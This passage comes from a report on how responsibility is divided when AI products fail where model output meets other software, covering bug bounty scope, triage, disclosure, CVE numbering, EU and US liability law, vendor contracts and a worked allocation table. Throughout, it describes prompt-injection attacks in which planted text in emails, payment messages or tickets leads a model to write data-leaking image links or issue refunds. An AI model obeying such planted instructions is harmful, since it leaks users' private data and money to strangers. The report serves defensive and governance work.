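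Researchers can easily overlook the limits on what a bounty permits them to test. Under an early 2025 version of Google's general bounty rules, the programme does not authorise testing of applications that belong to Google Cloud customers. Someone who finds the leak while using the accounting assistant normally can report it, but shouldn't treat Google's bounty as permission to attack the product.

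Small changes to the case would change the answers. If Microsoft's own assistant leaked the tax number because of a flaw in another company's display library, Microsoft's extension would cover the flaw if it was critical. Google's general rules offered $100 to $500 when Google controlled an integration but not the application behind it. Unlike Microsoft's extension, an earlier Anthropic disclosure policy excluded systems run by other companies, "even where under an Anthropic domain", and directed reporters to follow those companies' procedures.

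Under that earlier policy, the flaw involving Claude's Chrome extension and the Arkose page might have needed two reports, one to each company, although a user would have experienced a single attack. Microsoft's approach suits interface failures better because an outsider can rarely see who runs each piece of code. But it requires the company that receives the report to find the other owner, which a small builder may struggle to do.

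### How scope can decide ownership in advance

A scope rule mainly sets what a company will pay for. It can also determine who owns a failure when staff close a report as out of scope and nobody else picks it up.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a mode in which it can edit every file in its working folder without asking for approval. Other software on the computer may then run some of those files, and any resulting damage would be an interface failure. Under its rules, Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible for this behaviour and does not class it as a vulnerability.

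This rule is fair to a programmer who knows which files other programs will run, but harsher on one who expected to review the edits later and did not realise that another program would run them first. Because the rule treats both alike, a report about the second case could be rejected before anyone considered what the user could have known. However, Anthropic offers up to $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to document a security risk. If the instructions for this mode don't mention the danger from other software, a reporter could at least ask Anthropic to add a warning.

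OpenAI's requirement that an attack work half the time is a sensible way to screen out flukes, but it can also exclude attacks that rely on an unsafe renderer. The email attack that worked in half of OpenAI's tests would have only just met the requirement. Yet a renderer that loads every outside image is equally unsafe whether the model writes an image address that leaks data in 60% of attempts or 2%. As models get better at resisting planted text, fewer demonstrations of the complete attack will reach the threshold, even if the renderer stays the same. A reporter should therefore describe the renderer's behaviour separately and ask OpenAI to consider it under the conventional security programme.

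Companies can accept a problem without calling it a vulnerability. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI reports before the new programme, defined an "abuse risk" as a feature that could cause unexpected damage when used in an unexpected way. Google noted that such features often should not be disabled but still needed protections. That definition would fit the combination of a calendar and a program runner in Claude Desktop quite well.

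### Outside triagers

Many companies pay a bounty platform such as Bugcrowd or HackerOne to receive reports. The platform's staff, called triagers, check whether a report is in scope, whether it duplicates an earlier one and whether they can reproduce the problem. They may close it before anyone at the company has seen it, as happened with a report about the OpenAI log viewer.

Companies have good reason to use triagers, because popular programmes attract many weak reports. Under its rules, Anthropic may close theoretical or false reports from automated scanners or AI as "Not Applicable". But interface failures are especially easy to close by mistake. Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies give for excluding AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem could not be reproduced reliably. A triager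 who looks only at the model could apply all three reasons to an image leak, because the damage happens in the renderer.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that most of their forms asked only for the model's name or left reporters to add other details in their own words. AI developers told the researchers that they also needed to know the model's version, how the user reached it and where the user was. In an interface failure, how the user reached the model is often the most important detail because it identifies the renderer. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website, through its API and inside other companies' products.

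A reporter can make it less likely that the report is closed by mistake by stating near the top what data left the system, which page or program sent it, and which team could probably stop it. Dated screenshots also help because a hosted product can change without a visible version number, and the problem may then be impossible to reproduce. If a triager still closes the report, the reporter can ask why, add a clearer example, and write to the company's own security address.

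OpenAI's own safety and security teams will triage reports to its Safety Bug Bounty, according to the company's announcement, but the programme runs on Bugcrowd, and the announcement does not specify whether Bugcrowd's staff will screen reports first. It would be a real improvement if OpenAI's staff saw every report. Any company that uses outside triagers could adopt a narrower rule that an employee must approve closing any report that demonstrates private data leaving a product. Few reports would do this, so the extra work should be manageable.

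### Telling several companies

The security industry usually handles flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the reporter tells the supplier privately, allows time for a repair and agrees on a publication date. When a flaw affects several suppliers, a coordinator can contact them all. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Security teams have widely adopted its guide, according to Longpre and colleagues. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, also publishes guidelines for flaws that affect several suppliers.

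CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's products and lets reporters remain anonymous. It is most useful when the reporter cannot find the right contact, when suppliers disagree about who should act, or when there are too many suppliers for one person to manage. Its staff can track suppliers at different stages, such as when one has released a fix and another has not yet replied.

When several companies need to make their own repairs, it is usually best to tell them all at once. If one company repairs its product first, attackers may study the change and use the same flaw against the others. When only one company can make the repair, telling others mainly increases the chance that the report leaks, so they can hear about it later. An image leak often falls between these cases, because the builder can stop it alone but the model developer may want to train against that kind of planted text.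 The reporter can reasonably tell the builder immediately and the model developer soon afterwards, without waiting for the builder to finish.

Bounty rules can make it harder to report a failure that involves two companies' products. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to any third party without its written permission, but says they are free to report similar flaws in other organisations' services. Both rules are easy to follow when each product has its own copy of a flaw, but harder when one failure runs through both products. A reporter who shares the whole attack with the software's builder might lose a reward from Anthropic, or the legal protection it offers researchers who follow its policy.

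A reporter can write a separate report for each company about its own component. The builder needs enough to reproduce the leak safely, including what its renderer loaded. The model developer needs the model version, the text the model read and how often it complied. A messaging company needs only the link and a record of its server's request. The deploying organisation needs to know which data could leak and which setting would prevent it, but probably not how to repeat the attack. If a report to Anthropic wouldn't make sense without details of the other product, the reporter should ask in the first message for written permission to contact the other product's maker.

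Volunteers who maintain a display library may need more help than a large company would. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, which covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, commits the company to sending reports that a person has reviewed, with suggested fixes where possible. That is a good standard for anyone reporting to volunteers.

#### A shared report for AI flaws

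In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed a common system for sharing AI flaw reports across developers. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that followed in 2026, implements much of the proposal. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC.

The 12 existing reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues studied had little in common. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had 7 fields, while MITRE's form for AI incidents had 53. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight had some way to coordinate with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers passed reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Someone who wanted to warn everyone affected had to enter largely the same information in many forms.

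FLARE-AI replaces these with one form, which has six required fields and asks further questions depending on the answers. The reporter can download the finished report and send it privately, or choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies, coordinators and incident databases. By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating a collection of reports on unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

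The tool is most clearly useful for flaws that many models share, such as a jailbreak that works on all of them. It is less suited to interface failures. When a report names a model, the tool automatically adds that model's developer to the recipients, but the company that built the chat window may not be on the list. None of the organisations consulted is known mainly for building products on other companies' models. The designers leave for future work the flaws that spread through supply chains, including those that spread through dependence on another company's API. They have no results yet on whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

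Even so, a common format would help, because two companies arguing about a failure would at least be working from the same facts. The form could be more useful for interface failures if it included fields for the software that displayed or acted on the output and for the maker of that software.

### Who issues a CVE

Researchers, suppliers and customers use the number on a CVE entry to confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Security teams also use it to check whether their software needs an update.

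Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue CVE numbers. Many are software suppliers that cover their own products. OpenAI is one. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became one on 28 July. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the authority with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first chance to issue a number. If a flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, another authority must issue the number.

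A supplier therefore can't permanently block an entry by refusing to issue one, although its opinion carries weight. The programme's rules also forbid an authority from refusing solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud.

#### Flaws in a design

It is harder to get a vulnerability number for a design flaw than for a faulty line of code, because people may disagree about whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The numbering rules recommend counting insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to those settings. The dispute over MCP's development kits was partly about this distinction, and the numbers went to products built with the kits.

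It can also be unclear how many entries an interface failure should have. Under the rules, conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination should normally share one entry, while flaws that can be fixed independently should have separate entries. An image leak arguably fits both descriptions, since it requires both the model and the renderer, but a change to either could stop it. An entry for the renderer is more useful because the renderer's maker can name the version that contains the fix, while a model developer usually has no version in which the problem is completely gone.

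Products that share the same vulnerable code share a number, but products whose makers repeated the same mistake in their own code should get separate numbers. Most of the image leaks that researchers have found since 2023 are in the second group. Someone searching the catalogue would have to recognise the pattern across many entries, and would miss every product without an entry.

#### Flaws in a hosted service

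Flaws in hosted services often get no entry. OpenAI (2025) generally issues numbers for flaws in software that it distributes, but not for flaws on its own servers. It also excludes misconfigurations and model behaviour such as jailbreaks. A practical argument for excluding server flaws is that customers have nothing to install when a company repairs its own server, so a public notice may seem pointless.

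The CVE Program's rules use a different test. They recommend an entry when a flaw could cause significant harm or when people outside the supplier need to act or assess their risk. OpenAI's log page seems to meet this test because developers had to decide whether it was safe to open a flagged conversation. The starter application with the same behaviour meets it more clearly because OpenAI distributes it and developers have to update their own copies. Under OpenAI's policy, the same mistake could therefore get an entry if it appears in the starter code but not if it appears on the log page.

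Without an entry, customers may never learn that a flaw existed or when the supplier fixed it. A deploying organisation that finds a suspicious request in its records from last spring can't easily check whether the product was vulnerable then. It may need to know this to decide whether to warn its own customers. Researchers also lose a common reference, which makes it harder to notice that a company has fixed a flaw on one page and left the same flaw on another.

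A supplier could publish much of this without a CVE by posting a dated notice of what was wrong and which customers it affected. For existing CVE entries, the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a trial that addresses how a flaw in one component can have different effects on the products built on it. The trial could suit display libraries, since one builder may have blocked outside images and another may not have.

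Another trial, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, covers AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Such a company must not issue a CVE number for a product whose supplier is itself a numbering authority. For other products, it must contact the supplier first and can issue a number after 72 hours if no one else has. A model developer that found a leak in a small builder's chat window could therefore create the public record itself, which would help customers if the builder had no security team.

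### When to publish

Reporters who wait for every company to finish its repairs may wait indefinitely, but publishing too early gives attackers a working method. The problem is worse when several companies are involved, because the slowest can delay a warning about products that others have already repaired.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software. OpenAI reports these flaws privately at first and usually publishes them only with the supplier's consent, without committing to a fixed timetable. But it may publish without consent if there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, if OpenAI can't reach the supplier or if the supplier seems unlikely to act. It may also share the report with government agencies and coordinators.

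When outsiders report flaws to OpenAI, it asks them to keep the details private until it has a solution and then to agree on a timetable. Its two policies are a little one-sided, since OpenAI reserves exceptions for itself that it does not expressly offer to others. A reporter could fairly adopt the same exceptions and explain them in the first message.

It also helps to propose the same publication date to all the companies at the start. The reporter can postpone it for a company making visible progress, but a company that only says the failure is someone else's has given no reason for delay. Reporters should tell every recipient about any plan to publish. Longpre and colleagues found that companies and coordinators consider this information critical for prioritizing reports, yet only CERT/CC and Google asked for it on their forms.

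The reporter can also publish in stages. If users can protect themselves by turning off link previews or outside images, the reporter can announce that setting early and keep the attack method private until the fixes are ready. If no such setting exists, an early announcement helps users less, and the case for giving the companies more time is stronger. Evidence of real attacks would weaken that case, because users, if warned, could at least stop using the product.

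## Who pays under law and contract

Suppose a bank offers its customers a chatbot under the bank's own name. A software company built it on a model that it rents from a model developer. Planted text in a payment message leads the model to write an image address containing a customer's account details, and the chat window loads the image. A fraudster uses the details to trick the customer out of €4,000, and the bank spends €300,000 investigating the leak and warning other customers. (The figures are invented.)

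The fraudster owes all of this but will probably never pay, so the loss has to fall on the customer or one of the three companies. No court appears to have decided a case like this. The likely answers come from statutes, two decisions about other chatbot failures, and the companies' contracts.

### Whether a leak counts as damage

The most obvious law to try is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It requires manufacturers to compensate people for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. It covers software, including software used over the internet. But it probably wouldn't help the bank's customer, because it compensates only certain kinds of damage.

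The recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the EU directive, distinguish destroyed data from leaked data. They also say that privacy infringements and purely financial losses "should not by themselves trigger liability". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, covers much of what the directive excludes here.

| Harm | Product Liability Directive | GDPR |
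|---|---|---|
| A stranger obtains the customer's details | Not by itself | Yes, if a breach of the rules caused the customer damage |
| The customer loses €4,000 to fraud | Probably not, as a purely financial loss | Yes, if the customer can link the fraud to the breach |
| The customer develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, if a defect caused it | Yes, if the breach caused it |
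| An assistant deletes the customer's family photographs | Yes, unless the customer can recover them free of charge | Possibly |
| The bank spends €300,000 on its response | No, because only people can claim | No, so the bank has to look to its contracts |

A tool connector that deletes someone's personal files is therefore a bigger risk for its maker under this directive than a chat window that leaks them to a stranger, because deletion can create a product liability claim and a leak usually can't.

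The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. However, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release. An old chatbot could therefore come under the new rules if the software company replaced its model and this created a danger the company had not foreseen in its original risk assessment.

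Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no publicly known progress. People generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline they may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

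### Who would be liable if the damage did count

If the leak made the customer ill, a doctor confirmed it, and the chatbot was defective, the software company would be liable as the manufacturer. The bank might also be liable, even if it only bought the chatbot from the software company, because the directive also treats a company as a manufacturer if it presents itself as one by putting its name or logo on the product.

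A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, so the test suits interface failures well. The chat window would be hard to defend because it could have worked without loading strangers' images, and researchers had been publicising the danger since 2023.

The model developer is liable if the model was a defective component that made the chatbot defective. The customer would argue that people are entitled to expect an assistant not to obey instructions planted by a stranger. The developer would reply that people aren't entitled to expect this, because nobody can build a model that never obeys them. The directive does not settle this dispute. It exempts a manufacturer if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but planted instructions are a well-known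 problem, and the exemption doesn't cover known defects, even if nobody can fix them. Publishing a warning wouldn't be enough to avoid liability either, because under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

#### The component maker's defence

The model developer's best argument is the defence available to component makers, who are not liable if they prove that the finished product's defect "is attributable to the design of that product" or to the product manufacturer's instructions. The developer would argue that the defect is attributable to the design of the chat window, which the software company designed.

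This defence closely fits an image leak, but the word "attributable" is a problem because the model's output also contributed to the leak. If a court reads the word as "mainly attributable", the developer will often win, but if it requires the design to be the only cause, the developer will usually lose when the model itself was defective. The first reading seems better for image leaks because it puts the cost on the company that could most easily have prevented the harm. That reason is less persuasive if the developer also supplied the display code, as OpenAI did with the starter application that loaded outside images.

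The directive mostly does not cover volunteers who maintain a free display library. If the software company builds their library into a commercial product, the company is liable for the library's defects and cannot pass the claim on to the volunteers.

Liability for connectors is less clear. A manufacturer is liable for outside components that it integrates or consents to, but under the recitals, merely making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands does not count as consent. The maker of a host application that lets users add any connector they like should therefore be fairly safe from claims about the connectors themselves, while a maker that presents a connector as part of its own product is exposed to them. A marketplace run by the host's maker falls between these cases, and courts will have to decide how much endorsement a listing implies.

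#### Paying first and arguing afterwards

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them without working out which component failed most. A court that awarded the customer €20,000 could order the bank to pay all of it, and the bank could then seek a share from the others under national law. The attacker's involvement would not reduce the award, but the customer's negligence could, for example if the customer had not installed a security update.

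The customer also gets help with evidence. After the customer presents a plausible case, a court can order the companies to disclose what they know, and it must presume a defect if a company refuses to comply. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the customer may need to show only that a defect was likely. The companies can rebut these presumptions, but they will need good records.

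A company that controls its software after release also can't avoid liability by proving that a defect came from a later update or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A builder that learns of a leak and leaves it unfixed for months is in a weak position if the leak then causes damage the directive covers.

### Data-protection law

The GDPR is the better route for an ordinary leak. It divides companies into controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. The bank would normally be the controller. The software company and the model developer would normally be processors, unless one of them used the data for its own purposes.

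The bank, as controller, and its processors must all keep the data secure, but the bank has the wider liability. A processor pays only if it broke one of the regulation's duties for processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. A software company that let its chat window load any image may well have breached its security duty. The model developer has a stronger defence if it protected its own servers and only returned the text the application had requested. It is unclear whether "security" also requires a developer to train its model to resist planted text.

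As under the product directive, a customer can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies then divide the cost by their share of responsibility. The customer has to prove actual damage, but it need not be financial. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of personal data being misused can qualify. It also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove poor security, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. A bank would have difficulty proving this if it had never asked how its chatbot displayed images.

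The bank is also mainly responsible for reporting the leak. It must tell the regulator unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it must warn its customers if the risk to them is high. The processors must alert the bank when they learn of a leak, but they may never notice one that happens through an image.

### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Two other EU laws affect who should have known about the danger, though neither gives the customer a ready-made claim for compensation.

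Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build on their models. It must cover the model's capabilities and limits, the format of its output and, where relevant, how it interacts with outside software. This documentation could matter a great deal in a dispute. If it said that the model wrote Markdown and sometimes followed instructions planted in its input, the software company could hardly claim that it didn't know. If it omitted this, the developer would find it harder to blame the software that displayed the output. The Act also requires written agreements between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. A chatbot that decided who could borrow money would probably be high-risk, but one that answers questions about an account probably isn't.

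The Cyber Resilience Act covers software products sold in the EU, such as a banking app and the remote services it needs. It may not cover a chat window that exists only on the bank's website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. A researcher's demonstration with no real victim, such as the one PromptArmor did with OpenAI's log page, would not trigger that duty.

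Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to take care when choosing other companies' components, report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maker, and generally ship products with secure default settings. Since builders tend to keep defaults, the last duty could do more to prevent image leaks than any rule on compensation. Until then, the library's maker and the builder are largely free to choose the defaults.

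### Air Canada's chatbot

Outside the EU, the best-known decision about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

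Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

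The bank in the example should expect a similar response if it tells its customer to take the matter up with the software company. But the tribunal hears only small claims, up to C$5,000, as Lerners' *It was my chatbot not me* points out, and its decisions do not bind the courts. Moffatt's claim also differs from the customer's because it was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires reliance on a false statement. The bank's customer did not rely on a false statement, and the summary beside the leaking image may have been accurate.

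The tribunal also did not consider whether Air Canada or a supplier should ultimately bear the cost. No supplier took part, and Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The airline may have had a good claim against a supplier, or it may have written the wrong answer itself. With C$812 at stake, finding out would have cost more than paying. Many small chatbot failures will probably end the same way, with the deploying organisation paying because pursuing anyone else isn't worth the expense.

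### Google as an alleged component maker

American courts have a more developed rule on suppliers. In many states, including Florida, a component maker can be liable if its component is defective and causes the harm. It can also be liable for a sound component if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into a product, and the integration makes the product defective and causes the harm.

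In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this rule to AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She had also sued Google, where the company's founders had worked on language models. The court refused to dismiss the claim that Google was liable as a component maker.

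The court reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. The court held that these allegations, if true, could amount to supplying a component and substantially participating in integrating it into the app. It contrasted them with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker, but the court did not find substantial participation.

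Google disputed the facts. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) quotes a Google spokesperson saying that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. At that stage the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true, so it let her theory go forward without deciding who was right.

This suggests that the developer of the model behind the bank's chatbot probably did not take a substantial part in the integration if it offers the same model to everyone through an API, but might have if its engineers helped design the bank's chat window. In both cases, the first route would remain open if the model itself was defective. American courts would have to decide, as European courts would, whether a model that sometimes follows planted text is defective.

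The court's treatment of software is more helpful to victims of interface failures. It treated the app as a product as far as the claims arose from the app's design and not from the ideas its chatbots expressed. The defendants had argued that the app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Separating design from ideas was hard in Garcia's case because the harm came through conversation. It is much easier in an image leak, where nobody objects to the words on the screen and the whole complaint is about what the software did with them. A customer who had lost only money or privacy would still struggle, since American product liability law mainly covers physical injury and property damage.

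No trial tested the theory. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case. They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) describes the agreement as "in principle". The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The court documents did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell what share Google agreed to pay, if any. The settlement is not evidence that Google was a component maker.

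Later events showed why claimants look for a second company to sue. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and began looking for a buyer. People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company usually have to wait alongside its other creditors and may recover only part of what they are owed. Many application builders are small, and one serious leak could exhaust their money. If the model developer or the bank is also liable, the customer still has someone to collect from.

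### What OpenAI's terms shift to its customers

Contracts usually determine which of the companies pays. If the software company in the example rented its model from OpenAI on standard terms, the two most important documents would be the May 2025 version of the Services Agreement and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which OpenAI updated on 13 November. The *Service terms* prevail if the two conflict.

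| Question | Answer in OpenAI's standard terms |
|---|---|
| Who decides whether the output suits the product? | The customer, which is "solely responsible" for using it |
| Who pays if an outsider makes a claim about the customer's application? | The customer, including OpenAI's reasonable legal fees |
| Which outsiders' claims does OpenAI pay for? | Claims about intellectual property, with exceptions |
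| How much can the customer otherwise recover from OpenAI? | Usually no more than it paid OpenAI in the previous 12 months |

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from legal claims. OpenAI's indemnity covers intellectual property claims, such as copyright, but not claims over leaked data. It also excludes output that the customer has combined with products OpenAI did not supply, as happens in almost every chat window that another company builds.

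The cap on liability applies to both sides but doesn't protect them equally, because OpenAI's agreement exempts indemnities from it. Suppose the software company paid OpenAI €50,000 in the year before the leak, and the bank demanded its €300,000 from the software company. Even if OpenAI was partly at fault, the software company could recover at most €50,000 from it, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The software company might recover nothing, because the agreement also excludes most indirect losses. But if the bank's customers sued OpenAI over the chatbot, the software company would have to cover OpenAI's costs without any cap.

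OpenAI charges a small amount per request, cannot inspect every application and doesn't choose the renderer. If it had to insure every software company's display code, careful companies would pay higher prices to cover careless ones. This justifies leaving the cost of a faulty chat window with the software company. It is a weaker reason for making that company cover claims that arise mainly from the model, which the agreement also appears to do as long as the claim relates to the company's application.

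The terms work differently when the fault is in OpenAI's own software. If OpenAI's log page had leaked the bank's data, the software company could argue that OpenAI had broken its promise to follow its published security measures. Such a breach would remove the bar on indirect losses, but the 12-month cap would still apply. OpenAI also accepts no liability for features it labels as beta.

Disputes under the agreement go to private arbitration, which is partly why so little is publicly known about how companies divide these costs. A large bank may also treat the published terms as a starting point and negotiate its own. The questions in the table can help in comparing OpenAI's contract with Anthropic's or Google's, which matters because a cheaper model can leave the builder with more of the risk.

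### Why a contract cannot cancel the customer's claim

The bank's customer hasn't signed a contract with OpenAI or the software company. Those two can agree on which of them finally bears a loss, but their agreement can't take away anyone else's rights. Similarly, under the GDPR, a bank's agreement with its processors governs how they share the cost, not what the customer may claim. The Product Liability Directive goes further and prevents a manufacturer from limiting its liability even in a contract with the injured person.

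OpenAI's service terms make people responsible for what its personal agents, called Dots, do on their behalf. If a defect caused a Dot to delete a European user's photographs, that term alone could not defeat a claim under the directive. OpenAI could still argue that the user had been negligent, for example by giving the agent far more access than the task needed. A court could then reduce the award based on what the user did, whatever the terms said about responsibility.

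Contracts still apply when the companies divide the bill afterwards, but the directive leaves unclear whether a large model developer can use a liability cap to limit what it reimburses. The directive expressly lets a small software maker agree with the company that builds in its component that the company will not seek reimbursement. It contains no such permission for large companies. A software company that had paid a customer could therefore argue that a large model developer must contribute its full share despite the cap. The developer could reply that the directive leaves reimbursement to national law, which generally lets businesses agree on such limits. The developer's reading seems somewhat stronger, but until a court rules on it, the software company would be unwise to count on recovering more than its contract allows.

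## Agreeing on the division before release

The companies that build, supply and buy an AI product can settle many of these arguments before release, when nobody has lost money and defaults are still easy to change. They need a short document that lists who does what wherever other software displays or acts on the model's output.

### Writing the division down

The first step is to list every place where software displays the model's output, fetches something because of it or acts on it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives a useful starting list of web pages, database queries, scripts, emails and other programs that receive output automatically. It also warns about preview features and people who paste output into an administrator's page or a command line. The list should also include copies of the output that customers never see, such as those in logs and review queues.

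For each place, the parties name one company for each of the five duties: preventing, detecting, disclosing, repairing and paying. Other companies may help, but the named one is responsible for the result. The parties also record the default setting, the evidence that the owner must show the others, and a contact for reports. Reports should reach someone who can change the component, which a general support desk usually can't do.

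CoSAI asks suppliers for evidence such as audits, which helps customers choose between them. But a company can pass an audit while its chat window loads strangers' images, so the latest test results showing what the window loads would be better evidence about the window.

### A worked example

In this fictional example, a bicycle retailer buys a support assistant from a software company (the builder), which rents the model from a model developer on standard terms. Customers use the assistant through a web chat on the retailer's site. The assistant also posts summaries of difficult cases to the retailer's staff in Slack. It answers support tickets and issues refunds through a tool connector written by the company that makes the ticketing software.

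| Duty | Web chat | Slack channel | Ticketing connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Builder: load nothing from outside | Builder: turn off link previews for the assistant's posts | Builder: allow only the permissions in the agreement |
| Detect | Builder: record outside addresses in answers | Builder: record every link the assistant posts | Retailer: review refunds and closed tickets daily |
| Disclose | Retailer: tell affected customers | Retailer: tell affected customers and staff | Retailer: tell affected customers |
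| Repair | Builder: correct the display | Builder: correct the posting software | Builder: switch the connector off until a corrected version passes its tests |
| Pay | Builder | Builder | Retailer up to its chosen refund limit, builder above it |

The builder has most of the responsibilities because it wrote the web chat and the software that posts to Slack. The retailer handles disclosure because it knows its customers and usually has the legal duty to warn them, but it can only warn them if the builder promises to report a suspected leak promptly, say within 24 hours. A full entry for the web chat would also list the default (no outside images, fonts or previews), the evidence (test results for the current release) and the builder's security contact.

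The model developer isn't in any of the fifteen cells because it doesn't run any of this software, and the builder and the retailer can't assign duties to a company that hasn't agreed to them. If the builder switched to a search tool that runs on the model developer's servers, the table would need a fourth column, and the model developer would probably own part of it.

Three of the cells are hard to assign.

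#### Detecting a leak in Slack

Slack's server fetches the page for a link preview, so neither the builder nor the retailer has a record of the request. The builder is still the best owner of this failure because it knows which links the assistant posted and what private data it had read. The builder can raise an alarm when the assistant posts a link to an unfamiliar site, but it can't confirm that data leaked. The agreement should state this limit, or the retailer may take the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing leaked.

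The retailer's own approval process may miss the risk too. Slack advises organisations to list which app permissions they always allow and which need approval, and its example always allows posting messages. That is reasonable for most apps, but an assistant that can already read private data needs only this permission to leak it through a preview.

#### Repairing the connector

The ticketing company wrote the connector and is the obvious company to fix it, but it isn't a party to the agreement. The table therefore lists the builder's repair as switching the connector off, which the builder can do alone. The retailer would lose automatic ticket handling while the connector is off, so it should decide beforehand how its staff would handle tickets without it.

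#### Paying for wrong refunds

Suppose planted text in a ticket leads the assistant to refund a stranger. The retailer wanted refunds without staff approval, the builder made them possible, and the developer's model followed the text, so each company can blame the other two.

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have only that person's privileges. This is the safer default. A customer can ask for a refund but can't grant one, so under this rule a member of staff would have to approve every refund.

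If the retailer prefers automatic refunds, it can choose a daily limit, which ordinary software enforces. If the limit is €500 and an attack takes €800 in a day, the retailer would bear €500 of the loss because it chose automatic refunds, and the builder would bear €300 because its software should have stopped the payments at the limit. The companies might reasonably agree on a different split, but this one gives the retailer a reason to keep the limit low and the builder a reason to keep it working.

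*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a similar system. An AI agent sorts support tickets and uses another company's scheduling component. The organisation gives the component broad access and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can then reach customer accounts, and from there billing and refunds. In the example, the builder should therefore check permissions at every request. It should also refuse any connection that exceeds the agreed permissions, even at the retailer's request, until both have changed the agreement. CoSAI's chatbot example did not assign anyone this duty to refuse.

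### What each side needs from the other

The builder needs notice before the model's output format changes. When OpenAI changed GPT-5's default format, Dartmouth lost only some formatting, but a change that added formatting could send links and images to software that had never had to handle them. The builder also needs to know the model's weaknesses, including those nobody can fix, so that its own software can limit the damage. Any starter code the builder receives should be safe to use without changes.

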